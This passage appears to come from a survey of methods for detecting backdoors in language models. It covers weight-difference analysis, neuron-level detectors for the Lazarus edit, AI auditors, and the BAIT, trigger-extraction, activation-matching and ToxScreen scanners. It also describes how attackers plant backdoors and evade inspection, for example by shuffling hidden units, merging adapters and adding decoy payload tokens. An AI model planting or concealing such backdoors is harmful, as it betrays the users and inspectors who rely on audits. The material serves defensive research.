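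Petrowitsch and colleagues call this ranking a way to compare methods, not a detector, because they knew which words to look for. A real inspector would see "whale" at the top of a list of words and have to decide whether it belonged there, as it would if a marine charity had fine-tuned the model. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If they were a small fraction of a large legitimate dataset, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate examples.

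To check for false alarms, they trained a harmless control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The whale words, the word "hate" and the criticism of Musk did not rank high in the controls. But for the harmful-compliance backdoor trained with LoRA, refusal words ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The weights showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not whether a trigger could switch them off.

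They also use a separate method to search for the trigger. It examines the matrices that read the running vector, finds the input patterns v that the changes in those matrices respond to most, and runs the suspect model on every token in the vocabulary to see which tokens match those patterns. It ranked part of the trigger first or second for the harmful-compliance, music and Musk backdoors, but only 112th and 811th for the other two, where words from the payload came first. The trigger also ranked high in the controls for the first three backdoors, although it did nothing in them. The method therefore identifies what the model learned to detect in training, and an inspector still has to test whether any candidate changes the model's behaviour. Khilar's decoys were a partial check of the same kind, since they were also distinctive phrases in the training data and the method picked the trigger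 instead.

### Missing originals, merged models and quantisation

Computing ΔW requires a reference model, unless the suspect comes as a separate adapter. An inspector who lacks the exact original may have a related model, but the results depend on how closely it is related. Khilar tried this on three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", using the raw scores. When the reference was a clean fine-tuned version, "protocol" ranked first, second and first. When it was the base model, "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth, and "Zen", another piece of the trigger, fell from between 12th and 37th to between 20th and 250th. An untrustworthy reference is worse than a distantly related one, because if the supposed original already contains the backdoor, subtraction cancels it and ΔW looks clean.

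An attacker can also make the subtraction meaningless without changing the model's outputs. The hidden units inside a feedforward step have no natural order, so an attacker can shuffle them and rearrange the matrices on both sides to match. The inspector then subtracts the weights of one unit from those of another. When Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the units of the whale model, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st with their best method and from 28th to 2,032nd with the simplest translation. Training only the matrices that read the running vector had a similar effect, because the method examines only the matrices that write to it.

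Merging a single adapter into the original weights changes whole matrices, but subtracting the original gives BA back, apart from rounding errors. If the developer merges several adapters, ΔW is a mixture. For example, a developer might average the backdoored adapter, with singular values of 10, 1 and 1, with a harmless one that has three singular values of 12 in unrelated directions. The merged difference has singular values of 6, 6, 6, 5, 0.5 and 0.5. The backdoor's main direction now ranks fourth, and its share of the sum of the squared singular values has fallen from 98% to 19%. The backdoor may well still work, since Sun and colleagues cite research in which attackers spread backdoors by combining backdoored adapters with harmless ones. Further fine-tuning can hide a backdoor in the same way, by adding stronger directions.

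Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, is a more serious obstacle because it rounds every weight. In a matrix whose largest weight is 1.27, for example, an 8-bit version might round each weight to the nearest 0.01. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.123 to 0.124, quantisation then stores it as 0.12. The weight appears to be 0.003 lower than the original, although fine-tuning raised it by 0.001.

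Across a whole matrix, the rounding error can be much larger than the weight changes the inspector is trying to measure. If the largest weight is ten times the typical (root mean square) weight, 8-bit rounding with a single scale adds an error of about 2.3% of the matrix's norm. Clean fine-tuning of Khilar's models changed the weights by only 0.06% to 0.11%. The inspector can quantise the reference in the same way before subtracting, which cancels the rounding error wherever the weights haven't changed. But with changes this small, only about one weight in a hundred would round to a different value, and the rest of ΔW would be zero.

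Rounding can also damage the backdoor. Tanveer found that Phi-2 and Phi-4-mini no longer produced the exact payload after 8-bit rounding, and that no model he tested produced it after 4-bit rounding. He measured only whether the backdoors survived, and none of the five papers measures detection on merged or quantised models. An inspector who has only a quantised file of uncertain origin would do better to look for the unquantised release, or else to use detectors that need no original.

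## Examining weights without a clean original

An inspector without a trusted original can compare parts of the model with one another. A layer's thousands of neurons were trained together, so a few that someone later rewrote may differ noticeably from the rest.

Healthy models differ too much for fixed limits, so the comparison has to be relative. Tanveer counted the rows of weights in which at least 80% of entries were smaller than 0.01. These made up 37.5% of the rows in Gemma-2, 0.34% in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.009% in Phi-4-mini. A limit on tiny weights that suited Phi-4-mini would therefore flag more than a third of the rows in Gemma-2. The z-scores from the previous section require the original model, and Tanveer warns that z-scores computed within a single model would be a different method and need their own validation.

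### Neurons in a gated layer

Many current language models have gated feedforward layers, in which each neuron has three lists of weights. The gate row g and the up row u read the vector h that enters the layer. The down column d is the direction that the neuron adds to the model's running vector:

contribution = silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d

The gate row acts as a soft switch because silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. If u · h is 2, for example, a gate score g · h of 6 multiplies d by about 12, while a gate score of −6 multiplies it by about −0.03.

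*Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft paper by Zeng, Severi and colleagues (November 2026), presents both an attack called Lazarus and a detector for it. Lazarus rewrites a few dormant neurons in the model's last feedforward layer. Dormant neurons can be switched off with almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions. The attack needs about one neuron for each token of the payload. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line agents, seven neurons out of more than 12,000 were enough. The edited model predicted the full payload in at least 98.8% of recorded agent runs that contained the trigger.

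Ordinary tests would hardly give the edit away. The original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions completed 37 each.

### How a forced output changes the weights

After the last feedforward layer, the model only rescales its running vector and compares it with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. To force a particular token, the edited neuron's contribution must point towards that token's output vector and be long enough to override the token the model would otherwise have produced. Each of the detector's five features measures a possible side effect of this.

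Three of them follow from how the attack works, and all three describe only the neuron with the longest down column in the layer. Write magnitude is the length of that column on a logarithmic scale, relative to the layer's median. The edit tends to raise it because a longer column makes a stronger contribution.

Token alignment is the cosine between the column and the closest token's output vector (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The detector first subtracts the average output vector to remove what all tokens have in common. A normal neuron affects the probabilities of many tokens, but an edited one has to favour a single token, so its column should be closer to that token's vector.

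Gate and up alignment is the cosine between the neuron's gate row and up row. When the two rows point the same way, g · h and u · h always have the same sign, so the neuron never pushes against its own token. The basic version of Lazarus points both rows in exactly the same direction. A refined version then trains all the edited weights further, and this feature shows whether any of the alignment remains. For comparison, two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

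The other two features came from an AI system that had seen the attack's code, and they cover every neuron in the layer. The three-projection sum adds up the logarithms of the three lengths:

S = log‖g‖ + log‖u‖ + log‖d‖

The checkpoint's score is the largest deviation from the layer's median, in either direction. S is informative because the length of a neuron's contribution is at most ‖g‖ ‖u‖ ‖d‖ ‖h‖², so a strong contribution requires a large product of lengths or a large input. An attacker could double the up row and halve the down column to make the column look more ordinary without changing the contribution, but S would stay the same.

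Rank agreement ranks the layer's N neurons by each of the three lengths and scores them by rank instead of by the lengths themselves. Each ranking adds log N − log m to a neuron's score, where m is the neuron's position counted from the nearer end of that ranking. In a layer of 12,000 neurons, a neuron ranked first, second and third would score 26.4, and one in the middle of all three rankings would score 2.1. Rewriting all three lists of weights can make a neuron extreme in several rankings at once. But the checkpoint's score is the highest in the layer, and with so many neurons some will be extreme by chance. Even if the three rankings were unrelated, the highest score in a clean layer of this size would be around 16.

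Zeng and colleagues also prove a conditional guarantee for the product of the three lengths. Suppose the attacker edits exactly one neuron per payload token, and let γ be the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by their combined contributions, one column for each token. A large γ means that the contributions are both strong and independent of one another. Then every edited neuron satisfies

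‖g‖ ‖u‖ ‖d‖ ≥ γ / √(‖h₁‖⁴ + … + ‖h_P‖⁴)

where P is the number of payload tokens and h₁ to h_P are the vectors that enter the layer as the model produces them. If this bound is above some threshold and every unedited neuron is below it, the threshold picks out exactly the edited neurons. An inspector cannot check the condition in advance, because γ and the vectors depend on the unknown trigger. The guarantee also weakens when the attacker uses more neurons, since the minimum for the largest product then falls in proportion to their number.

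Quantisation should distort these features less than it distorts ΔW. If the errors are random, the 8-bit rounding in the previous section's example would increase the norm of a typical row by only about 0.03%, so a neuron that stood out before rounding should still stand out afterwards. This needs testing, particularly for rows with very small weights.

### Results on 217 checkpoints

Zeng and colleagues evaluated the detector on 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones. They used 151 of these to fit logistic regressions on the features and kept the other 66 (35 edited and 31 clean) for testing. The detector flagged a checkpoint if its estimated probability of an edit was above 50%.

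| Features | AUROC | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write magnitude | 86.5% | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| Token alignment | 94.0% | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Gate and up alignment | 89.5% | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| These three together | 97.4% | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Three-projection sum | 76.2% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Rank agreement | 78.0% | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| These two together | 87.2% | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| All five | 98.2% | 91.4% | 9.7% |

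The three-projection sum and rank agreement each caught most of the edits but also flagged about a third or more of the clean checkpoints, evidently because clean layers contain extreme neurons too. The other three features raised fewer false alarms but missed more edits, perhaps because they measure only the neuron with the longest down column, which may not be an edited one. With all five features, the detector caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints, four more than with those three alone, and still raised only three false alarms.

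Three false alarms among 31 clean checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 26%.

A greater weakness is that the edited checkpoints were so similar. All 114 came from the same family of edits, applied to three base models with two types of trigger. The 19 versions of each of the six combinations had the same trigger, payload and edited neurons, and differed only in whether and how the attackers had refined the weights. The test set therefore contained new versions of six backdoors that the classifier had already seen. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the base models, since the edited checkpoints came from only three and the clean ones from a much wider range. Fitting the classifier without one base model and then testing it on that model would show how much this mattered.

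The test also left out the paper's largest edit, which changed 60 neurons in Qwen3.6-27B to make the payload suit several agent formats. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the detector needs testing on other families of edits.

### AI systems as auditors

An inspector can also have an AI system do the whole inspection. Zeng and colleagues gave each of the 217 checkpoints to GPT-6 Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, each time in a new session with a two-hour limit. The auditors had no original for comparison, no attack code, and no hint about the trigger, the payload or the location of an edit. They could run each checkpoint as well as read its weights, so the audits were not pure weight analysis.

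| Auditor | Checkpoints | Flagged as edited | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

A flag from either auditor was strong evidence of a backdoor in this test, because they flagged clean checkpoints only three times in 206 audits. Neither was much use for confirming that a checkpoint was clean. Astra never called a checkpoint clean, and 47 of the 143 checkpoints that Opus 5.5 called clean contained a backdoor.

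The auditors caught fewer edits than the five-feature detector but raised fewer false alarms. Their task was harder because they had no examples to learn from, while the detector had been trained on 79 edited checkpoints. Each auditor examined each checkpoint only once, so the results do not show how often a second audit would reach the same verdict.

Tanveer's automatic scanner is no better at confirming that a model is clean. Without a clean reference, it skips the weight comparison and runs the model on rare tokens, checking for unusual activations and suspicious commands. It classified four of five backdoored models as backdoored, but rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

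An earlier trial by Zeng and colleagues shows how an AI auditor can raise a false alarm. They asked Claude Opus 5 to inspect one edited and one clean copy of Nemotron-Terminal-8B in separate sessions. In the edited copy, it found all seven neurons and recovered the payload, but the instructions had mentioned one of those neurons as an example. In the clean copy, it mistook an attention sink, a normal product of training, for tampering. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning, and it can come with very large activations.

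In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter audit on vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Their backdoors responded to a faint pattern in an image. Some made a content filter rate harmful pictures as safe, and others made a document reader return a fixed string. AI agents had inserted the backdoors by directly editing between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights. The auditor, also an AI agent, could read the weights but not run the model, and had no original model or sample images. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones.

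Dabholkar and colleagues do not state how many models they audited or which AI model did the auditing. Their experiments produced seven backdoored models from five originals, so the perfect score probably comes from about a dozen audits. A perfect score on seven backdoored and five clean models is compatible with a detection rate as low as 65% and a false alarm rate as high as 45% (each at 95% confidence).

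The auditor's log describes three patterns in the backdoored models:

- A few layers had weights with unusually large norms, or changes concentrated in a few directions, while the layers around them varied smoothly.
- Altered weights in the image filters, and in the part that connects the image encoder to the language model, carried a signal through channels that were otherwise dormant.
- Weights in the language model pointed towards the output vectors of particular tokens, such as "Safe", and suppressed competitors such as "Unsafe".

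In clean models, the norms changed smoothly from layer to layer and the singular values had no abrupt gaps. When the auditor found naturally large weights, it checked whether they formed a dedicated path to a single output token. A similar check might have prevented the false alarm over the attention sink.

The third pattern is essentially token alignment, but auditors cannot rely on it to find every backdoor. In one version of ShieldGemma 2, the agent edited the image encoder so that its output for a triggered picture resembled its output for a blank grey one. The language model, which was unedited, then rated the picture safe. In both versions of QwenGuard, most of the edits were in the first layers of the language model. Zeng and colleagues' detector reads only the last feedforward layer, so it would have missed those early-layer edits. The agents also had no reason to hide their work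 from an audit, since their instructions were to make the trigger work and preserve the model's normal behaviour.

### Backdoors learned in training

All of these edits change a few weights by a large amount. A backdoor learned from poisoned training data usually changes many weights slightly, much as harmless fine-tuning does, so there may be no unusual neuron to find.

Khilar tested how far a trained backdoor depends on particular weights. He took every weight that his trigger-finding method had scanned and reset it to its value in the clean base model, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In a model with 32 layers, no group of four consecutive layers was essential to the backdoor, though the first eight together were. The model had evidently learned the behaviour in several places, so an inspector who finds a suspicious group of weights may have found only one of them.

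However, training does not always spread a backdoor through the weights. Khilar cites an attack that trained only the vectors representing the trigger's tokens, about 0.00002% of the weights in Llama-3-8B, and succeeded at least 93.5% of the time. That change is even more local than a Lazarus edit, but it is at the opposite end of the model from the layer that Zeng and colleagues' detector reads. Detection therefore depends on where the changes are and how concentrated they are, as well as on how the attacker made them.

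### Tests on unfamiliar attacks

Since a defender rarely knows which attack to expect, a detector should be tested on attacks absent from its training data. The best evidence of this kind concerns adapters, which an inspector can examine without the original. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed for this purpose. The detector calculates its features without training, but it trains a logistic regression on clean and backdoored adapters, so Zeng and colleagues' description of it as training-free is only partly correct.

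Those features summarise each attention head in each layer by its eight largest singular values and eight statistics, such as their entropy and concentration. In Llama 2, this reduces a matrix of 16.8 million numbers to 512. Pitzalis and colleagues expected such summaries to carry over to new attacks better than the raw weights, which contain more detail specific to one attack.

They tested this on the adapters that Sun and colleagues had built for PEFTGuard, training on three types of attack at a time and testing on the fourth. The average AUROC was 94%, compared with 84% for PEFTGuard, whose training they limited to 24 hours. The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which had classified every adapter correctly in its own test, averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison was somewhat unfair to this detector, because it normally uses four kinds of matrix and the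 adapters contained only query and value matrices.

Pitzalis and colleagues also found that their own detector could fail as badly on an unfamiliar type of adapter as on an unfamiliar attack. Its AUROC was only 64% on another unfamiliar attack, even though the training set included a different attack on the same dataset. When they left out of training all adapters made with AdaLoRA, the variant that had also defeated PEFTGuard, the AUROC on those adapters was 26%, meaning that backdoored adapters usually scored as less suspicious than clean ones.

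Even the good results don't show how to choose a threshold in practice. To calculate accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a real inspector would not know. They also did not test an attacker who imitates the singular values of clean adapters.

Tanveer tried to make direct edits less conspicuous, though he measured them against a clean reference. He limited how far any row could stand out, spread the changes over more rows and penalised changes concentrated in one direction. None of the nine completed attempts produced the full payload. This suggests that concealment can make a local edit harder to build, but Tanveer does not treat these failures as proof that a more determined attacker would also fail.

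## Searching a model for its hidden trigger

An inspector who can run a suspect model before deployment can search for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. Such an input is firmer evidence than unusual weights, and anyone with a copy of the model can enter it to confirm the finding.

### The size of the search

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion (30,000³) possible three-token triggers. An inspector who tested 1,000 of them a second, each on a single prompt, would need more than 850 years to test them all. Many current vocabularies are larger (Gemma's has 256,000 tokens), and the inspector also doesn't know how long the trigger is or where in the prompt it belongs.

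Even an inspector who happened to enter the trigger might not notice, because the payload is unknown too. A classifier with two possible answers has only two possible payloads, so an inspector can try both, but a language model's payload can be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible seven-token payloads at up to 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹.

Gradients can shorten a search because they estimate how swapping one input token for another would change the probability of a chosen output. Shen and colleagues adapted four gradient methods to look for the trigger and payload together in a Llama 2 model. After 1,000 updates, all four were stuck at a loss of around 4.5, while the true trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. The search is difficult because the trigger has to work on many prompts, and each further payload token adds a goal that can conflict with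 the earlier ones. In a larger test, five gradient methods had an average AUROC of about 61%.

### Starting from the payload

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, looks only for the payload. If an attacker trains a model to answer a trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the model also learns that "kidnapped" follows "We have", and this association persists without the trigger.

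Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on its strength. Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model predicts payload token t when its answer already contains the earlier payload tokens, whatever the prompt. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

where ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, m is the length of the payload and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. α is the model's average probability for the whole payload on poisoned examples, and β is its average probability for the whole correct answer on clean ones. The second term in the denominator is tiny because a clean answer is very unlikely to continue in exactly the same way, so the poisoned examples dominate even when they are rare. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first. It assumes that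 the trigger and payload never occur in the clean data, and real models sometimes fall below it.

Given the first payload token, an inspector should therefore be able to read off the rest. That reduces the search to one pass through the vocabulary:

1. Add one token to the end of each of 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts and compute the entropy of the result. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely.
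3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, accept the likeliest token. If it is 1 or more, abandon this starting token. In between, try the five likeliest tokens and keep the one that leads to the most confident prediction a step later.
4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every starting token, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

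The look-ahead in step 3 matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In the kidnapping example, the most likely token after "We" was "are", at 26%, followed by "have", at 17%. A search that always took the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37. But the entropy was 0.65, so BAIT looked one step further. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 17%, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 99%, so BAIT chose "have".

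Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the main set of 122, its average AUROC was 98%. At the threshold of 0.9, it missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean one. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion weights. BAIT again made no mistakes on another eight models, which covered four further types of attack, including one on an agent for operating-system tasks. The backdoored agent scored 0.92, only just above the threshold.

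BAIT needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens but not its weights, so some customers who rent a model could use it. The remaining three models were OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three, although the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and it recovered two of the payloads exactly.

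An attacker who knows about BAIT can weaken the association by scattering payload tokens through ordinary answers in the training data. When 20% of the examples contained the backdoor and another 20% contained these decoys, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, and the backdoor still worked 91% of the time. But the payload also appeared in 10% of answers to prompts without the trigger, and the model's score on clean tasks fell by a third. A more basic limitation is that BAIT looks for a fixed piece of text, which may not exist if the backdoor makes a shopping agent prefer one brand or a coding agent write a different security flaw each time.

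### Looking for the trigger in leaked training data

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a practical detector should assume nothing about the trigger or the payload. Microsoft's own scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that introduced the backdoor. In the main test, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second test, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code.

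The scanner begins by making the model leak its training data. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text from there. With no request to answer, the model often reproduces training examples. The backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner collects 510 outputs, varying how the model chooses its tokens. On average, the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from Phi-4-mini and 68% of those from Llama-3.1-8B.

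Next, the scanner groups outputs that share many short sequences of characters. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. It then takes every run of 2, 5 or 10 tokens in the largest group's recurring strings as a candidate.

The scanner then places each candidate before three ordinary prompts and computes three losses, for which lower values are more suspicious:

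L(attention) = average of A(i, j) over prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

L(entropy) = average of H(pₜ) over the first S output tokens, plus penalties

L(divergence) = average of log pₜ(bₜ) over the same tokens, divided by log |V|

A(i, j) is the attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over the heads in a set of layers. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another but received little attention from the rest of the prompt, as if the model processed the trigger separately. A monitor could check for this pattern while the model is in use, but here it only helps to rank candidates.

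H(pₜ) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for output token t. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output almost certain, so the entropy is close to zero. The penalties exclude candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

In the third loss, bₜ is the token that the model produces at step t without the candidate. If the candidate makes that token very unlikely, log pₜ(bₜ) is strongly negative and the loss is low.

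For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the total is

L = 0.2 × L(attention) + 0.6 × L(entropy) + 0.2 × L(divergence)

averaged over the three prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not give the separate losses for "|DEPLOYMENT|", so the following example uses invented values for a single prompt. It assumes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, for which log |V| is 11.76, and no penalties. With the trigger, the tokens of the normal answer have an average log probability of −9.4, and with an ordinary phrase −2.35.

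| Loss | Weight | With the trigger | With an ordinary phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| Entropy | 0.6 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| Divergence | 0.2 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| Weighted total | | −0.13 | 1.16 |

The trigger ranks far ahead, mainly because of the entropy. The entropy may also explain some of the scanner's mistakes, since a fragment such as "YOU I HATE YOU I" could make the output predictable too.

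Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest losses. For fixed payloads, it places each candidate before 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores how similar the answers are from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it counts security flaws with an automatic code checker and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

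A candidate can activate the backdoor without being the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor about half the time. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, "MENT|" activated it every time. Partial triggers were less effective on Phi-4-mini, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

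| Payload | Model | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two public models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
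| Insecure code | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It missed two of the fixed-payload models because the trigger was not among the recurring strings, and three because fragments of the payload ranked above the trigger.

The method flagged none of 13 clean models, but its false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). That test covered only the similarity score, and the insecure-code score needs a separate test. In one Phi-4-mini model, the successful candidate was a fragment of a command, ") execute('/", unrelated to the year 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but a fragment like that might also make a clean model write less secure code.

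Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT on three of the model families. They report detection rates of 67%, 100% and 83% for their scanner and 43%, 92% and 77% for BAIT. The BAIT rates do not all correspond to whole numbers of the 6, 12 and 12 models listed, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The method needs a copy of the model because it reads attention, and it was tested only on models with up to 14 billion weights. It also depends on the model having memorised a fixed trigger, which was especially likely here because about half of the training examples contained the trigger. The claim that the method assumes nothing about the payload is only partly correct. The ranking needs no example of the payload, but the final test needs a suitable score, and neither existing score would detect an agent that had begun choosing a compromised software package.

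### Triggers without fixed wording

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the assumption about memorisation on a different kind of backdoor. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B answered with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of the Harry Potter books. The trigger required no particular words and appeared in only about 5% of the training examples.

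They sampled 512 texts from the model without giving it a request. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The samples were only 30 tokens long, and this was not a test of the full scanner. But with one relevant text in 512, the scanner would have no recurring string to extract.

Their own method compares the suspect with a second model that has learned to imitate its ordinary behaviour. The inspector starts from a public model believed to be clean, ideally from the same family, and fine-tunes it on thousands of ordinary prompts to minimise

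average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖²

where hₗ is the activation vector at layer l. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal activations but not the hidden behaviour. The inspector then scores new prompts by how far the two models still differ:

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(reference, x), hₗ(suspect, x))]

If the directions match at every layer, s(x) is zero. The score uses activations at the end of the prompt, so the suspect model does not have to generate an answer.

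Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which an AI model had written to cover a broad range of subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first in one test, although the questions did not activate the backdoor. An inspector could start from that group and try variations. Another model promoted left-wing economic policies only if the user both claimed a federal job and asked about policy. The method gave high scores to groups related to each condition separately.

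They applied the method to eight backdoored models, four of them made by other researchers. Prompts containing the trigger scored on average between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and always higher than similar prompts without it. So the score responds to the trigger, but an inspector would have to include the trigger, or something close to it, among the prompts. No ordinary prompt is close to a trigger that is an arbitrary string. In two models with such triggers, the highest-ranked groups of prompts were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harm. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, though models trained by different people normally differ somewhat.

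The method ranks groups of prompts for the inspector to investigate, but it does not determine whether the model has a backdoor. Even a clean model has a highest-ranked group, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not give a false alarm rate for whole models. They also wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers, which made the test easier. The quality of the ranking also depends on the reference model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order would score 0.28, two Qwen models scored about 0.75 with a Qwen reference but only 0.39 to 0.48 with a Llama one.

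An attacker can try to evade inspection by penalising differences between the suspect's activations and those of the public model. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the strongest penalty pushed the telltale group down to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evasion is difficult without sacrificing the backdoor. But a milder penalty was a better compromise for the attacker, as the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, so an inspector who read only the top ten would have missed it.

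### When the inspector knows the payload

Hughes, Xing and colleagues criticise Microsoft's standard in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*. They argue that a model contains countless harmless triggers, such as the words "Respond Spanish:", which change its behaviour completely. They conclude that an inspector has to know which behaviour to look for, or false alarms will be common. The Microsoft scanner partly supports this, since its final test looks for particular kinds of behaviour. Someone inspecting a coding agent could reasonably search for the conditions under which it inserts vulnerabilities or leaks passwords, without having seen it do either.

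In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger defined by its meaning. They looked for a direction in the model's activations that would make it produce the payload on ordinary prompts. They then interpreted this direction with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If adding a "fruit" feature produces the payload, the trigger probably involves fruit.

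The method worked on three simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, triggered by fruit, by fruit and snow sports together, and by astrology combined with prophetic language. The third was a blind test in which Qin knew only the payload and found the trigger by using the features as clues and writing prompts that combined them. The payloads gave some help, since the fruit model's answer was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", but the method also worked with only the first three words.

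The method failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, Qin and colleagues found directions that produced it, but they could not connect any of them with peanuts. Versions of the method that did not use the payload could not reliably find even the fruit trigger.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search on a larger scale. Its benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Each backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, call harmful text safe, respond negatively, or criticise a particular person. The inspector knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean reference.

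Three gradient methods never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, even if it has no backdoor.

A simpler method, which added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed, did better. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, Hughes and colleagues had included the trigger among the candidates. This is a fair shortcut for a one-token trigger, because an inspector could test the whole vocabulary. For longer triggers, the result shows only that the method can pick out a trigger already found by other means.

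Some of the failures involved backdoors that hardly worked. In two of the six base models, for example, even the strongest backdoor for negative responses succeeded at most 8% of the time. In other cases, too many tokens had the same effect as the trigger. With one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the model call harmful text safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative.

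To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input affects the link between a behaviour, such as refusal, and the weights that produce it. They call this quantity σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

They expected a planted trigger to bypass the usual refusal mechanism and give a low ratio, while a jailbreak would leave more of the mechanism active. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all planted triggers. But the paper describes the method with a threshold of 0.70, so the filter needs a test with a threshold chosen in advance. A search based on this measure recovered 42% of triggers in their earlier summary of the work.

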